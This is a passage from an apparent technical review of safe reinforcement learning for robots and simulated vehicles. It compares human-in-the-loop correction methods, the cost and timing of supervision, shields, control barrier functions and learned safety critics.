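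HIL-SERL uses the corrections to learn which actions lead to reward, rather than only copying them as HG-DAgger does, so the robot can become better than its teacher. Its policies succeeded in all 100 trials on each of the 12 individual tasks. Luo and colleagues also trained HG-DAgger on ten of these tasks with comparable human help, and it succeeded in 54% of trials on average. HIL-SERL took 1 to 2.5 hours to train on most tasks, and 6 hours on fitting a flexible belt around two pulleys.

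To find out how much the corrections contributed, Luo and colleagues trained some policies without them. To compensate, they gave those policies 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 or so.

| Success after training | No human data | Demonstrations only | Demonstrations and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 0% | 48% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 0% | 0% | 100% |
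| Flipping an object in a pan | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Takeovers suit slow, careful tasks much better than fast ones. Corrections made a big difference in the two assembly tasks but were unnecessary for flipping, which depends on one fast movement that a person can't usefully take over partway through. For a similar task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, Luo and colleagues chose to use 30 demonstrations and no live corrections.

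### How much help is too much?

HIL-SERL does not penalize the robot for takeovers, so the operator has to keep it from depending on them. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly guiding the robot all the way to success. When the operator does this, the program overestimates the value of the situations that came before the takeover, much as HACO's agent overvalued the edge of the road, and training can become unstable. They found that robots improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let them explore.

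Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) add in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* that intervening at every minor mistake makes the policy too reliant on help. They wrote a standard procedure for when their operators should step in. Li and colleagues, however, found that HACO worked better with frequent takeovers. When the person took over less often and for longer, the agent's test success fell from 83% to 40%, though this was another single run. HACO may cope better with frequent takeovers because it can penalize the agent for each one.

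An operator who steps in early prevents more collisions, but the robot gets less useful experience and may be unable to manage alone. Waiting longer leaves less time to prevent an accident.

### What the robot studies measured

Luo and colleagues report success, training time, the time needed to complete each task and the intervention rate. On the tasks they plotted, the intervention rate eventually fell to zero. Their main results do not include a count of broken parts. They note that a computer started up after the robot had assembled parts of its motherboard, and they take this as a sign that training had not damaged the components. The startup shows that those parts worked at the end, but not how worn they were or whether the team had replaced any parts earlier.

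Even if nothing was damaged, that would be weak evidence that takeovers prevented damage. The 32,000 steps for the memory card amount to at least 320 attempts, or about 670 if every attempt was as quick as the finished policy's. At the damage rate in Voigt and Haddadin's most destructive tests (one object in more than 1,000 attempts), a run as short as this would more often than not break nothing even without a supervisor. For tasks involving contact, Luo and colleagues' robot arms also had a springy controller with built-in limits, similar to the one that probably protected Voigt and Haddadin's plugs. The experiment didn't separate the controller's effect from the operator's.

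SiLRI, a system from Zhao and colleagues, accounts for people's corrections being better in some situations than in others. It estimates how consistent the operator is in each state. The robot stays close to the operator's actions where they are consistent and relies more on what it has learned from reward where they vary a lot. Zhao and colleagues tested SiLRI on eight tasks with two kinds of physical arm, measuring success, the share of steps under human control and the length of each attempt. They did not include collisions or safety stops in these measures.

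In the hardest task, hanging a decorative knot on a hook, SiLRI's finished policy succeeded in all 15 trials, HG-DAgger's in eight and HIL-SERL's in none. HIL-SERL had achieved perfect scores in its own study. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger space the robot had to explore, since their objects could move by up to 30 cm along each axis and the gripper could rotate freely. In that earlier study, Luo and colleagues had started the memory-card task within a range of 4 cm and six degrees. HIL-SERL's success there may therefore have depended on prior knowledge about where the robot needed to go as well as on the operator's corrections.

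HG-DAgger did better than the reinforcement learning methods in the first ten minutes, with a similar or lower share of human control. That could help prevent damage, because a robot's early attempts are likely to be its clumsiest. Later, HG-DAgger got worse at the knot task as it copied more of the operators' poor corrections. Its finished policy closed the lid of a bin in 14 of 15 trials, but in only one of 15 when someone moved the bin as the gripper approached, whereas SiLRI still succeeded in 14 of 15.

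*ReF-HIL* (2026) compares a newer method with HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and SiLRI on five tasks with a physical robot arm. As before, training starts with 20 demonstrations, a person can correct the robot, and the paper measures success, human intervention and efficiency.

The intervention rate is a poor substitute for a count of collisions. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists three main situations where HIL-SERL's operator has to step in: the robot hovers around one spot, it keeps moving away from its target, or an obstacle threatens to block it or cause a collision. Only the last involves an obvious risk of damage. Operators could record the reason for each takeover, and the robot's controller could log every time it reached a force limit. Researchers would then know how many takeovers were meant to prevent damage, and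 how often the robot pushed too hard anyway.

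## The cost and errors of human supervision

Even a complete log of takeovers and force limits would not show whether the supervision was worth paying for.

### When supervision pays

Supervision pays for itself when

wages + remaining losses < losses without supervision.

In an example with invented figures, a robot arm spends ten hours learning to insert connectors under a supervisor who costs $40 an hour. Without supervision, the arm would ruin 20 connectors, each costing $5 to replace, including labour. The supervisor prevents 80% of this damage, so the total cost with supervision is $420 ($400 in wages and $20 in connectors), compared with $100 without it. Even if the supervisor prevented all the damage, the wages would be four times the cost of the connectors.

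Now add a 2% chance per run that the unsupervised arm will wreck itself, at a cost of $30,000. The expected loss rises by 0.02 × $30,000 = $600. If the supervisor also prevents 80% of the wrecks, the answer flips:

| Expected cost per run | Without supervision | With supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Connectors only | $100 | $400 + $20 = $420 |
| Connectors and a possible wreck | $100 + $600 = $700 | $400 + $20 + $120 = $540 |

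The owner would rarely see this benefit, because the arm survives 98% of unsupervised runs, and in those runs a supervisor would have looked like a waste of more than $300. Trial runs may not reveal the danger either, since an owner who trained 50 arms without supervision would have a 36% chance of wrecking none.

In the second case, the supervisor has to prevent at least $400 of the $700 expected loss, or 57%, so mistakes by the supervisor could easily make supervision cost more than it saves. The calculation leaves out the time that corrections save by speeding up learning, which may be their main benefit when the parts are cheap.

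### Late takeovers

A takeover can fail if it comes slightly too late. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) tested takeover timing with simulated cars, in situations where a planning program had found a way to avoid a collision. When the expert took over 0.3 seconds later than planned, the collision rate rose from 11.1% to 28.0%. Taking over earlier than planned brought no clear improvement.

A takeover can also prevent a crash but come too late to teach the right lesson. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) describes a robot that drifts off its path towards a tree. If the supervisor takes over just before the impact, the robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path, so it needs rescuing again. Zhu, Meger and Dudek measured the effect of delay on a simulated humanoid robot, using a program as the supervisor to control the timing. They trained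 HG-DAgger on equal amounts of data with short, medium and long delays. Runs ended early, as they do when the robot falls, about three times as often after training with long delays as after training with short ones.

Supervisors' delay in taking over makes it hard to tell which action caused the problem. Some learning programs penalise the last action before a takeover, but *Q-OIL* found that this action was typically no worse than the actions that people let pass. Takeovers tended to follow several steps in which progress had stalled or reversed. *ValueFormer* (2026) therefore places the start of a failure 1.5 seconds before the takeover, and leaves the 3.5 seconds before that unlabelled because it is unclear when the trouble began. Supervisors react more slowly when distracted, so a fixed correction like this will overestimate some delays and underestimate others.

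Zhu and colleagues instead asked supervisors to rate how late each takeover had been, from 1 (the agent had made a minor mistake) to 4 (it had crashed, or the supervisor could no longer prevent a crash). Their program uses these ratings to learn a penalty for each action. If a fairly inattentive supervisor took over during one stretch of driving, and an equally or more attentive one let another stretch pass, the first stretch should have the higher total penalty. The policy then learns to copy the supervisor and to avoid actions with high penalties.

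This method was tested with human supervisors in three simulated traffic settings. On a four-lane highway, the finished policy crashed or left its permitted lanes in 34% of runs, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. An older method, which assumes that people take over promptly, failed in every run. The improvement over HG-DAgger was smaller at a roundabout (24% against 36%) and an intersection (40% against 45%). Part of the highway improvement came from extra unsupervised runs, whose crashes served as examples of what to avoid. Without those runs, the failure rate was 50%. With a real car, those extra crashes would count as losses.

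### Inconsistent takeovers

*GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently people decide when to take over from a robot. Two operators watched 100 videos of robots failing at 52 tasks. They watched each video five times and marked when they would step in. For both operators, more than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings. For one of them, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. A third of a second is slightly longer than the delay that more than doubled the collision rate in *RoG-DAgger*. Live takeovers may be even less consistent, because from the second viewing onwards the operators knew how each video would end.

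Because of this inconsistency, the same action can lead to a takeover on one occasion and to success on another. Suppose action A scores 10 points half the time and loses 1 point the other half, while action B always scores 4. Most learning programs track only the average score, so they choose A, which averages 4.5 points.

The GAINS program estimates the whole range of possible scores. To choose an action, it draws several candidates from the policy and picks the one with the best average over the lower part of its range. If that part is the lower half, A is worth −1 and B is worth 4, so the robot chooses B. In the actual experiments, the robot earned 10 points for success and lost one point for a safety violation or for the step just before a takeover.

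Zhang and colleagues tested GAINS on four simulated tasks. People decided when to take over, but a trained program made the corrections, which made them more consistent in quality. On the box-arranging task, GAINS reached 94% success, and its finished policy committed no safety violations. When the team switched off the cautious choice of actions, success fell by about 13% and the robot committed an average of 28 more violations during training.

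Removing a different component, one that strengthened learning from successes, lowered both the success rate and the number of violations. The robot had become overly cautious and made little progress.

In these simulations, a violation meant that the robot left the workspace, exceeded a speed limit or collided with itself. Zhang and colleagues also trained real robot arms to pick up a spoon and insert a USB plug. These arms reached over 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes, but the team did not report on violations for them. The evidence that GAINS makes exploration safer therefore comes from simulation.

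### Wrong corrections

SiLRI, the system that Zhao and colleagues built, deals with corrections that are themselves poor. Its program fits a bell curve to the human actions in each situation s, with an average β(s) and a spread σ(s). The robot's policy π should then stay within a limit of roughly

‖π(s) − β(s)‖ ≤ κ × σ(s),

where κ is a constant. The limit is tight when people reach for the decorative knot, since they all move in much the same way, and loose when they fumble to get it over its hook.

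A separate network sets how strongly imitation counts in each situation. In the cabinet-opening task, the average weight on imitation first rose above 1 and later settled at around 0.3. In another task, a robot trained with a fixed weight of 0.5 learned just as fast at first but got worse as it took in more poor corrections.

This method can wrongly treat consistency as a sign of skill. If operators all make the same mistake in the same place, σ is small and the program makes the robot copy the mistake closely.

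Zhao and colleagues also compared a skilled and an unskilled operator, who took an average of 99 and 125 steps to push a T-shaped block into place. Each trained one robot with SiLRI and another with HG-DAgger. Near the end of an hour's training, SiLRI averaged about 74% success across the two operators. HG-DAgger averaged 63%, and its range extended down to 40%. Each operator trained only once with each method, so this is weak evidence that SiLRI depends less on the operator's skill than HG-DAgger does.

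Under SiLRI's written procedure, operators let the robot make some of its own mistakes. They complete the task themselves in the first three to five attempts. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, they leave it alone until time runs out, and step in early only after it has made the same error twice in the same place. Until then, a built-in limit on where the arm can move has to protect the equipment.

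Human takeovers can themselves cause problems. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, cites earlier work in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover made a robot's arm and hand jump abruptly. *ROVE* treats recorded takeovers as a mix of good and bad examples.

### Losing concentration

After watching a robot succeed for an hour, a supervisor has good reason to expect it to succeed again. Zhu and colleagues noticed that their supervisors sometimes failed to react in time. At other times, supervisors saw a mistake developing but waited to see if the car would recover, or took control too late to prevent a crash.

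Zhu and colleagues suggest that supervisors trust a policy more as it improves, and therefore react later. But they built this assumption into the experiment by asking supervisors to tolerate larger errors as training went on. They also did not count supervisors' lapses, so their study cannot show how quickly attention fades when a machine is mostly reliable.

In the invented example, the unsupervised arm wrecks itself in one run out of 50, so a supervisor would watch for an average of 500 hours between potential wrecks. If the supervisor still prevents 80% of the connector damage but only half of the wrecks, supervision saves $80 + $300 = $380, less than the $400 in wages. Supervision is most valuable for rare, expensive failures, and a bored supervisor seems especially likely to miss those.

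### Robots that ask for help

If the robot can tell when it needs help, the supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, measure the burden on the supervisor as

burden = C × (L + I),

where C is the number of times the robot hands over control, L is the time lost in switching back and forth, and I is the average length of an intervention. If each switch costs 30 steps, two interventions of 20 steps create a burden of 2 × (30 + 20) = 100 steps. One intervention of 40 steps creates a burden of only 70, although the intervention rate is the same.

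ThriftyDAgger uses two tests to decide when to ask:

- **Novelty.** The program trains several copies of the policy on different random samples of the human's actions. If the copies disagree strongly about what to do, the situation is probably unfamiliar.
- **Risk.** The program estimates the chance that the robot will complete its task from here, giving less credit for later success, and subtracts it from 1.

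The robot asks for help if either score is too high. The risk score is needed because a familiar situation can still require great precision, as when a robot brings a fork close to someone's mouth. The supervisor specifies how often the robot should ask for help, such as on 1% of steps, and the program sets each threshold so that 1% of the robot's past situations would have scored above it. The robot has to meet a stricter standard to get control back, so that control doesn't switch too often between it and the supervisor.

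Hoque and colleagues had ten people supervise three simulated robots while working on a separate concentration task. Compared with the next best method, ThriftyDAgger improved the robots' performance by 80% and the people's performance on their own task by 58%. This is encouraging for wage costs, since a supervisor who can do other work costs less per robot.

The risk score measures the chance of failing the task, so a harmless timeout counts the same as a bent pin. The thresholds also depend on how often the supervisor is willing to help, not on what a failure would cost. Someone training a robot with expensive parts would have to set a larger budget for the supervisor's help.

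In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to recognize situations it cannot get out of by itself. In their simulations, these included a peg dropped off a table and a running robot that had landed on its back. When the agent calls for help, a person resets it and labels its recent states as reversible or irreversible.

The labelling needs few answers, because everything before a reversible state must also be reversible and everything after an irreversible state must also be irreversible. The supervisor labels the middle state of the record, which settles one half, and then repeats the process on the other half. About ten answers can label 1,000 steps. In a maze, 3,260 answers covered 200,000 states. At 0.8 seconds per answer, the speed of the Pong supervisor, that would take 43 minutes, compared with 44 hours for labelling every state individually.

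A classifier trained on the labels teaches the agent that irreversible states are worth less than any others, and requests help when it predicts that the agent is probably stuck. The agent needed 80 resets in a tabletop task and 124 in the peg task, or roughly one for every 25,000 steps.

This means a person has to watch much less, but the agent calls for help only after the peg has fallen, which would be too late to prevent a bent pin. While waiting for help, the agent may also move at random to collect more examples of irreversible states. This made learning faster in the maze, but a real arm that has just jammed a plug could do more damage by moving at random. If the classifier wrongly labels a stuck agent as fine, help may not come for a long time. Xie and colleagues did not test the method on real robots.

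### Automated helpers

Software can also make the corrections. AutoSERL, by Liu and colleagues, builds a helper from a single demonstration. If the arm strays more than 2 cm from the relevant part of the demonstrated path, the helper guides it back. If the arm stops making progress near the object, the helper moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. Once the robot succeeds with fewer than ten corrections in an attempt, the helper switches off. When Liu and colleagues left the helper on during drawer opening, performance peaked and then declined because the robot came to rely on it.

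AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 attempts on each of its six tasks, after 8 to 45 minutes of training. On five of the tasks, it needed no more training time than HIL-SERL, which relies on a human operator. But the objects stayed in the same place throughout this comparison, and the robot already held whatever it had to insert or hang.

When UniIntervene, by Deng and colleagues, detects stalled progress, it searches a memory of past takeovers for the most similar situation and steers the arm towards a good state that followed. It may step in at the wrong moment if it estimates progress poorly, and it is less reliable for failures that its memory doesn't cover. Deng and colleagues still want a person available for rare or unsafe failures.

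Lin and colleagues compared both systems with their own, UniIntervene++, and with HIL-SERL on five tasks using one real robot arm: transferring a ring, inserting a tube, inserting a USB plug, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. After training, they tested each method 60 times on each task.

| Method | Success after training | Human control during training |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
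| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

AutoSERL did worst on ring transfer, succeeding in 53% of attempts. In one recorded attempt, the gripper closed without catching the ring, and the helper then guided the empty gripper along the demonstrated path. AutoSERL's own tasks had not required the robot to pick anything up.

UniIntervene++ can hand control to the robot's learned policy, to a helper that steers towards a successful demonstration, or to a task-specific program of movements and grips. A scheduler learns which to use and receives a small penalty each time it chooses anything other than the policy. It also regularly runs the policy alone to measure how much it has improved. On ring transfer, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training.

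Across the five tasks, people and software helpers together controlled the arm for 56.04% of training steps, so the robot still needed a great deal of help even though software had replaced nearly all the human control. Much of this help depended on prior knowledge. Lin and colleagues removed the task-specific program on two tasks, and success fell to zero on both. The human-control figure doesn't include the labour of preparing such a program, but the break-even calculation should.

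### Fewer takeovers and the same danger

Lin and colleagues' software registers some safety interruptions, but they do not separately report the number of safety stops, collisions or broken parts, so the fall in human control does not show that the robot caused less damage. They report that the remaining human takeovers came mostly early in training, when the untrained policy could enter unsafe states. The helpers may have removed the routine corrections and left dangerous moments as common as before.

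Intervention rates also vary a lot between experiments. When a robot arm learned to wipe a whiteboard with HIL-SERL, people controlled the arm for 30.5% of training in Deng and colleagues' study and 63.1% in Lin and colleagues', even though the two teams share members and used the same model of arm.

Supervision wages fall only if the supervisor can leave the arm unattended. The longest UniIntervene++ run, on ring transfer, took 131 minutes, and people controlled the arm for 0.30% of that time, or about 24 seconds. If someone has to stand by for all 131 minutes, wages for that time are no lower than with HIL-SERL, and the supervisor has even less to do, which makes it harder to stay alert. If one person could supervise four arms at once, wages in the invented example would fall from $400 to $100 per arm. The supervisor would then need to prevent only 14% of the expected losses to cover those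 wages, instead of 57%, but each arm would have to wait safely while the supervisor dealt with another.

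## Built-in rules that filter actions

A robot arm needs protection that works when its supervisor is busy. Engineers can put software between the learning agent and the motors to check every command and change the dangerous ones. Nobody has to watch while the software runs, but it needs prior knowledge about what is dangerous. People can write this knowledge as rules, or a program can learn it from earlier failures.

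### Fixed limits

The simplest rule is a fixed limit on force, speed or position. If the limit is 10 newtons and the policy outputs 14, the controller applies 10. A spending cap does the same for an agent that buys things. A limit takes almost no time to compute, works from the first attempt and doesn't depend on the learning algorithm.

Workable limits can be hard to set, since a force limit low enough to protect a plug may also be too low to insert it. Voigt and Haddadin's team scaled up the forces for this reason, and their robot arms then damaged dozens of parts.

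A fixed limit on position also ignores momentum. An arm that moves at 0.5 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² needs

0.5² / (2 × 5) = 0.025 metres

to stop. If the software reacts only when the arm reaches the edge of its workspace, the arm overshoots by 2.5 cm and may hit whatever is there. The software has to step in earlier, and how much earlier depends on the speed. To do that it needs some model of how the machine moves.

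### Shielding a water tank

A *shield* is a component that checks each action a learning agent proposes against a formal rule and replaces any that breaks it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute a shield from the rule and a rough model of the agent's surroundings.

One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve to learn which water levels use the least energy for heating. Water leaves the tank at 0 to 1 litre per second and enters at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

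Alshiekh and colleagues write this rule in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", with one step per second. Most of the rule reads

G(level > 0) and G(level < 100) and G((open and X close) → (XX close and XXX close)).

Under the last part, if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. A matching part covers opening.

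A program then computes the shield as follows:

1. It combines the rule and the model into a list of possible situations, each with a water level and a record of how recently the valve switched. The tank has 602 of them.
2. It treats the problem as a game. The agent chooses the valve setting, and an imaginary opponent chooses the flows within the stated ranges.
3. It marks every situation that breaks the rule as lost.
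4. It works backwards, and also marks any situation from which the opponent can force the agent into a lost one.
5. When it finds no more lost situations, it allows an action only if none of the possible results is lost.

The model measures the level in whole litres, so safe levels run from 1 to 99. If the valve has to stay open for one more second, 2 litres may flow in and none out, so the level must be no higher than 97. The same reasoning gives the other limits:

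| Seconds before the valve can switch again | Highest safe level if open | Lowest safe level if closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 2 |
| 2 | 95 | 3 |
| 3 | 93 | 4 |

The shield therefore stops the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres or closing it below 4. At other levels the agent can experiment freely, subject to the three-second rule. The shield requires no information about the heater.

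The agent can't break the rule, however badly it has learned, as long as the real tank stays within the model. If the tank springs a leak and loses 1.5 litres per second, the shield still lets the agent close the valve at 4 litres, and the tank runs dry within three seconds. The proof doesn't cover this case, because any behaviour outside the model counts as a win for the agent in the game.

### Shields in simulation

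Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four kinds of simulation. In a small grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. In a larger grid, it also had to avoid a moving opponent. A simulated car had to drive around a block without hitting the walls, and its shield needed data only on which walls were within 60 pixels. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and could surface early only if it had rescued a diver. The last simulation was the water tank. Where they report a time, computing the shield took two seconds or less.

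The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded agents also learned faster in most of the tests, probably because they spent less time on useless actions. The paper plots rewards but doesn't count violations, so it can't show how many accidents the shields prevented.

In *Seaquest*, the agent saw only the screen, but the shield read its information directly from the simulator. A shield on a real submarine would have to rely on an oxygen gauge, which can fail.

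When a shield replaces an agent's action, the designer has to decide whether to penalize the agent for its original choice or give it the reward the substitute earned. In the larger grid, the agents that received penalties settled on a worse route. The only agent that found the best route received no penalties, and it could also give the shield three actions in order of preference. But an agent that receives the substitute's reward has no reason to avoid the dangerous action, since the shield always replaces it with a safe one.

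### Taking the shield away

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents trained with a shield learn to act safely on their own. They trained agents on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, with and without a shield, and compared the resulting policies. The shield improved performance during learning in every case. In most experiments, however, the policies learned with it were less safe than those learned without it, even when the agents received a penalty for every blocked action.

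The shield had probably hidden the danger from the agent, just as the takeovers at the edge of the road had for the driving agent. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training. An owner who uses one therefore has to keep its sensors and model working for as long as the machine runs.

### When there are too many situations to check

The tank has 602 situations, but the total grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an inspection robot that shares narrow factory corridors with transport robots. If each robot can be in 100 places, two robots have 10,000 possible arrangements and four have 100 million.

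The solution is to check only the situations that could arise soon. While the robot drives along a corridor, the software calculates the risk of each route the robot could take from the next junction, given how the other robots might move. The shield then blocks any route that is too much riskier than the safest one.

Because the threshold is relative, the shield always leaves at least one route open. This keeps the robot from getting stuck, but if the robot is already in a bad position, the shield will allow a dangerous route. The shield can also miss a danger just beyond the number of steps it checks. The calculation has no guaranteed finishing time, so Könighofer and colleagues recommend the method only for machines that can wait for the result.

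### Control barrier functions

A car's position and speed vary continuously, so nobody can list all its situations. Control engineers often use a *control barrier function* instead. This is a formula h that gives each state a number, which is zero or more if the state is safe and negative if it isn't. The filter requires that

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) × h(current state),

where η is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the machine may approach the edge of the *safe set*, meaning the states where h is at least zero. If the machine starts in the safe set and meets this condition on every step, it never leaves.

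Suppose a car must stay at least 2 metres behind the car in front, so h is the gap minus 2. Let each step last a tenth of a second, and let η, the largest fraction by which h may fall in one step, be 0.1. If the gap is now 10 metres, h is 8 and must be at least 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 on the next step, so the gap may shrink to no less than 9.2 metres. The car in front is driving at 20 m/s, and the agent proposes 30 m/s, which would shrink the gap to 9 metres. The filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition, lowering the speed to 28 m/s. If the gap were 3 metres, it would allow at most 21 m/s.

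Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, were among the first to combine such a filter with reinforcement learning. Their agent starts with a crude model of the machine. A Gaussian process, which is a statistical method, then estimates the model's error and how uncertain that estimate is. The filter leaves a margin for the uncertainty, such as two standard deviations for 95% confidence. In the example, if the estimate of the next gap has a standard deviation of 10 cm, the filter keeps an extra 20 cm and allows only 26 m/s. The margin shrinks as the agent collects data.

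Two simulations compared two standard learning algorithms with and without the filter. In the first, the agent had to balance a pendulum within one radian (57 degrees) of upright. The initial model overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40%, but the filtered agents never left the safe region, while the unfiltered ones went far outside it. In the second, the agent controlled the fourth of five cars in congested traffic. Almost every unfiltered run had collisions, even late in training, while none of the filtered runs did.

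One of the two algorithms never learned to drive well in the second test, with or without the filter. The filtered version was still safe, which is useful to an owner who can't predict whether learning will succeed.

Cheng and colleagues also made the agent less dependent on its filter by training a second network to imitate the filter's past corrections and adding its output to the agent's proposals. By the end of the pendulum training, the filter no longer made any corrections.

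The main weakness is that somebody has to provide a valid safe set, meaning a set of states from which the machine can stay safe. The gap minus 2 metres doesn't define one, because slowing from 30 to 28 m/s in a tenth of a second would require a car to brake at 20 m/s², roughly twice what ordinary tyres allow. A valid formula would have to include speed as well as distance. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that computing valid safe sets for real machines is difficult.

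When no available action meets the condition, the filter selects the one that comes closest. If the selected action never falls short by more than ε, h can drop as low as −ε/η. With η at 0.1, a shortfall of 5 cm per step could eventually bring the car 50 cm too close.

### Filters that learn from failures

A team may have no formula for danger but plenty of examples of it. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, used such examples to train a *safety critic*, a network that estimates how likely the agent is to break a rule soon. The critic learns from the relation

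risk = 1 if the current state breaks the rule, and otherwise γ × expected risk at the next step,

where γ is a number below 1 that makes distant dangers count for less. If the risk of a proposed action is above a threshold, a separate *recovery policy* takes over and steers towards lower risk. Otherwise the agent continues with its task.

In one simulated navigation task, γ was 0.8 and the threshold was 0.3. A collision that is sure to happen in five steps has a risk of 0.8⁵ = 0.33, so the recovery policy takes over. At six steps the risk is 0.26, so the agent carries on.

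To train the critic, Thananjeyan and colleagues deliberately made the agent break the rules before learning began. In the navigation tasks, for example, they steered the agent into the nearest obstacle.

| Task | Recorded steps | Steps in a forbidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 |
| Maze, seen through a camera | 20,000 | 3,466 |
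| Lifting a block without toppling others | 20,000 | 363 |
| The same, with a moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 |
| Real surgical robot avoiding obstacles | 6,000 | 649 |

The agent hardly ever broke a rule while learning the first two tasks, but only after hundreds of deliberate violations. The method moves many of the failures to an earlier stage, where people can control them. This may be worthwhile if the early collisions are gentle. It would make little sense for the connector pins in Voigt and Haddadin's study, unless the team had old plugs it was willing to damage.

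The method could probably work with much less data. In the block-lifting task, it still worked well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000. If the share of forbidden states stayed the same, about 18 of those 1,000 steps would be in forbidden states.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared the methods by dividing successes by violations, after adding one to each. *Recovery RL* scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation, and three times higher on the real robot. These ratios can be misleading, because a method can raise its score by succeeding more often without causing less damage. The paper also plots successes and violations separately, and *Recovery RL* generally did better on both on the real robot, though the robot experiment used only three runs per method.

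The filter failed in different ways in simulation and on the real robot. In most of the simulated tasks, the recovery policy was usually in control when a violation occurred (in the block-lifting task, this was true of at least 95% of violations). The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy couldn't escape it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the critic could trigger a request for human help in such cases. On the real robot, the recovery policy was not in control during any of the violations. The critic had failed to detect the danger from the camera images, so it wouldn't have triggered a request for help.

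### Overestimating the danger

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains a critic to overestimate danger so that it misses less of it. The method doesn't need any earlier failures, and learns only from a signal showing whether the agent has just failed. During training, the program raises the critic's risk estimates for actions that the current policy favours and lowers them for actions already in the records. Actions that the agent has rarely tried therefore get higher risk estimates than the data alone would give them.

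Before each step, the agent draws up to 100 candidate actions until it finds one with a risk below the threshold

(1 − γ) × (χ − recent failure rate),

where χ is the failure rate that the designer will accept and γ is 0.99. If χ is 3% and the agent recently failed in 1% of its attempts, the threshold is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. If it recently failed in more than 3%, the threshold is negative and no action passes. The agent then takes the least risky candidate.

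In five simulated tasks, including a walking robot that must not fall, this reduced the failure rate during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. But the agents still failed quite often early in training, even when Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the acceptable rate to zero. A new critic hasn't learned to recognize failure, so its estimates are poor even when they are cautious. The failure rate dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 attempts, which is a lot for a robot that can break when it falls.

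The paper also proves that total failures grow no faster than the square root of

number of states × number of actions × number of steps,

apart from a constant, if the designer tightens the limit over time. For a toy world with 100 states and four actions, that is 20,000 failures in a million steps. The theorem shows that failures become rarer, but it offers little comfort to someone who can afford only one.

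Failures during training fell well below their earlier level when the experimenters gave the critic some prior knowledge, in the form of 1,000 steps of simulated driving with positions labeled safe or unsafe. But learned filters can still make many mistakes, as the remaining collisions in *VLA-Stem* show.

### A physics-based fallback for bad supervisors

A filter can also protect a machine from its human supervisor's mistakes. Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024), in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, extended their earlier driving method, HAIM-DRL, to cope with supervisors who are tired, distracted or bad drivers. The new system adds a physics-based controller, which uses a traffic-flow model like those in driver-assistance systems. The program estimates the value of the person's action and the controller's, and carries out the one with the higher estimate.

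Huang and colleagues claim that the learned policy will do at least as well as the physics-based controller even when human guidance gets worse. The argument works if the program's estimates of each action's value are correct. If the person swerves, which is worth 4 points, and the controller would brake, which is worth 10, the program brakes. If it never chooses an action worse than the controller's, its total score can't be worse either.

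Real estimates contain errors, and small ones can add up. If each estimate is wrong by up to e points, the program may choose an action 2e points worse than the controller's. If later rewards count for 1% less with each step of delay, the losses over a whole drive can reach 2e/0.01 = 200e. With an error of only 0.05 points per estimate, the program could lose 10 points, the full value of the controller's action in the example. Huang and colleagues combine several networks to make the estimates more accurate, but this can't remove the error entirely.

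The estimates may also be least reliable when the fallback is most needed, because the system, like HAIM-DRL, learns values from human preferences alone. If a supervisor keeps making the same mistake, its estimated value could rise, and the program might then choose it over the controller's action.

Even a perfect guarantee would be only as good as the fallback controller. A traffic-flow model describes how cars follow one another and change lanes, and it may be no help with a mattress in the road. Huang and colleagues report that their system drove more safely than earlier methods in a range of scenarios, including some with poor human guidance. This is good evidence that the fallback helps on average, but it doesn't establish a minimum level of safety.

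### Can people write the rules?

Saunders and colleagues, who trained their blocker on a person's decisions, argue that hand-written rules do not scale to settings where accidents take many forms. Alshiekh and colleagues admit that the main drawback of shielding is that it needs an approximate model of danger. They consider this unavoidable, because when the safe actions depend on the situation, the agent cannot identify them without such a model. They also argue that a rough abstraction is enough, since it can leave out everything that doesn't affect the rule, as the tank's abstraction leaves out the heater.

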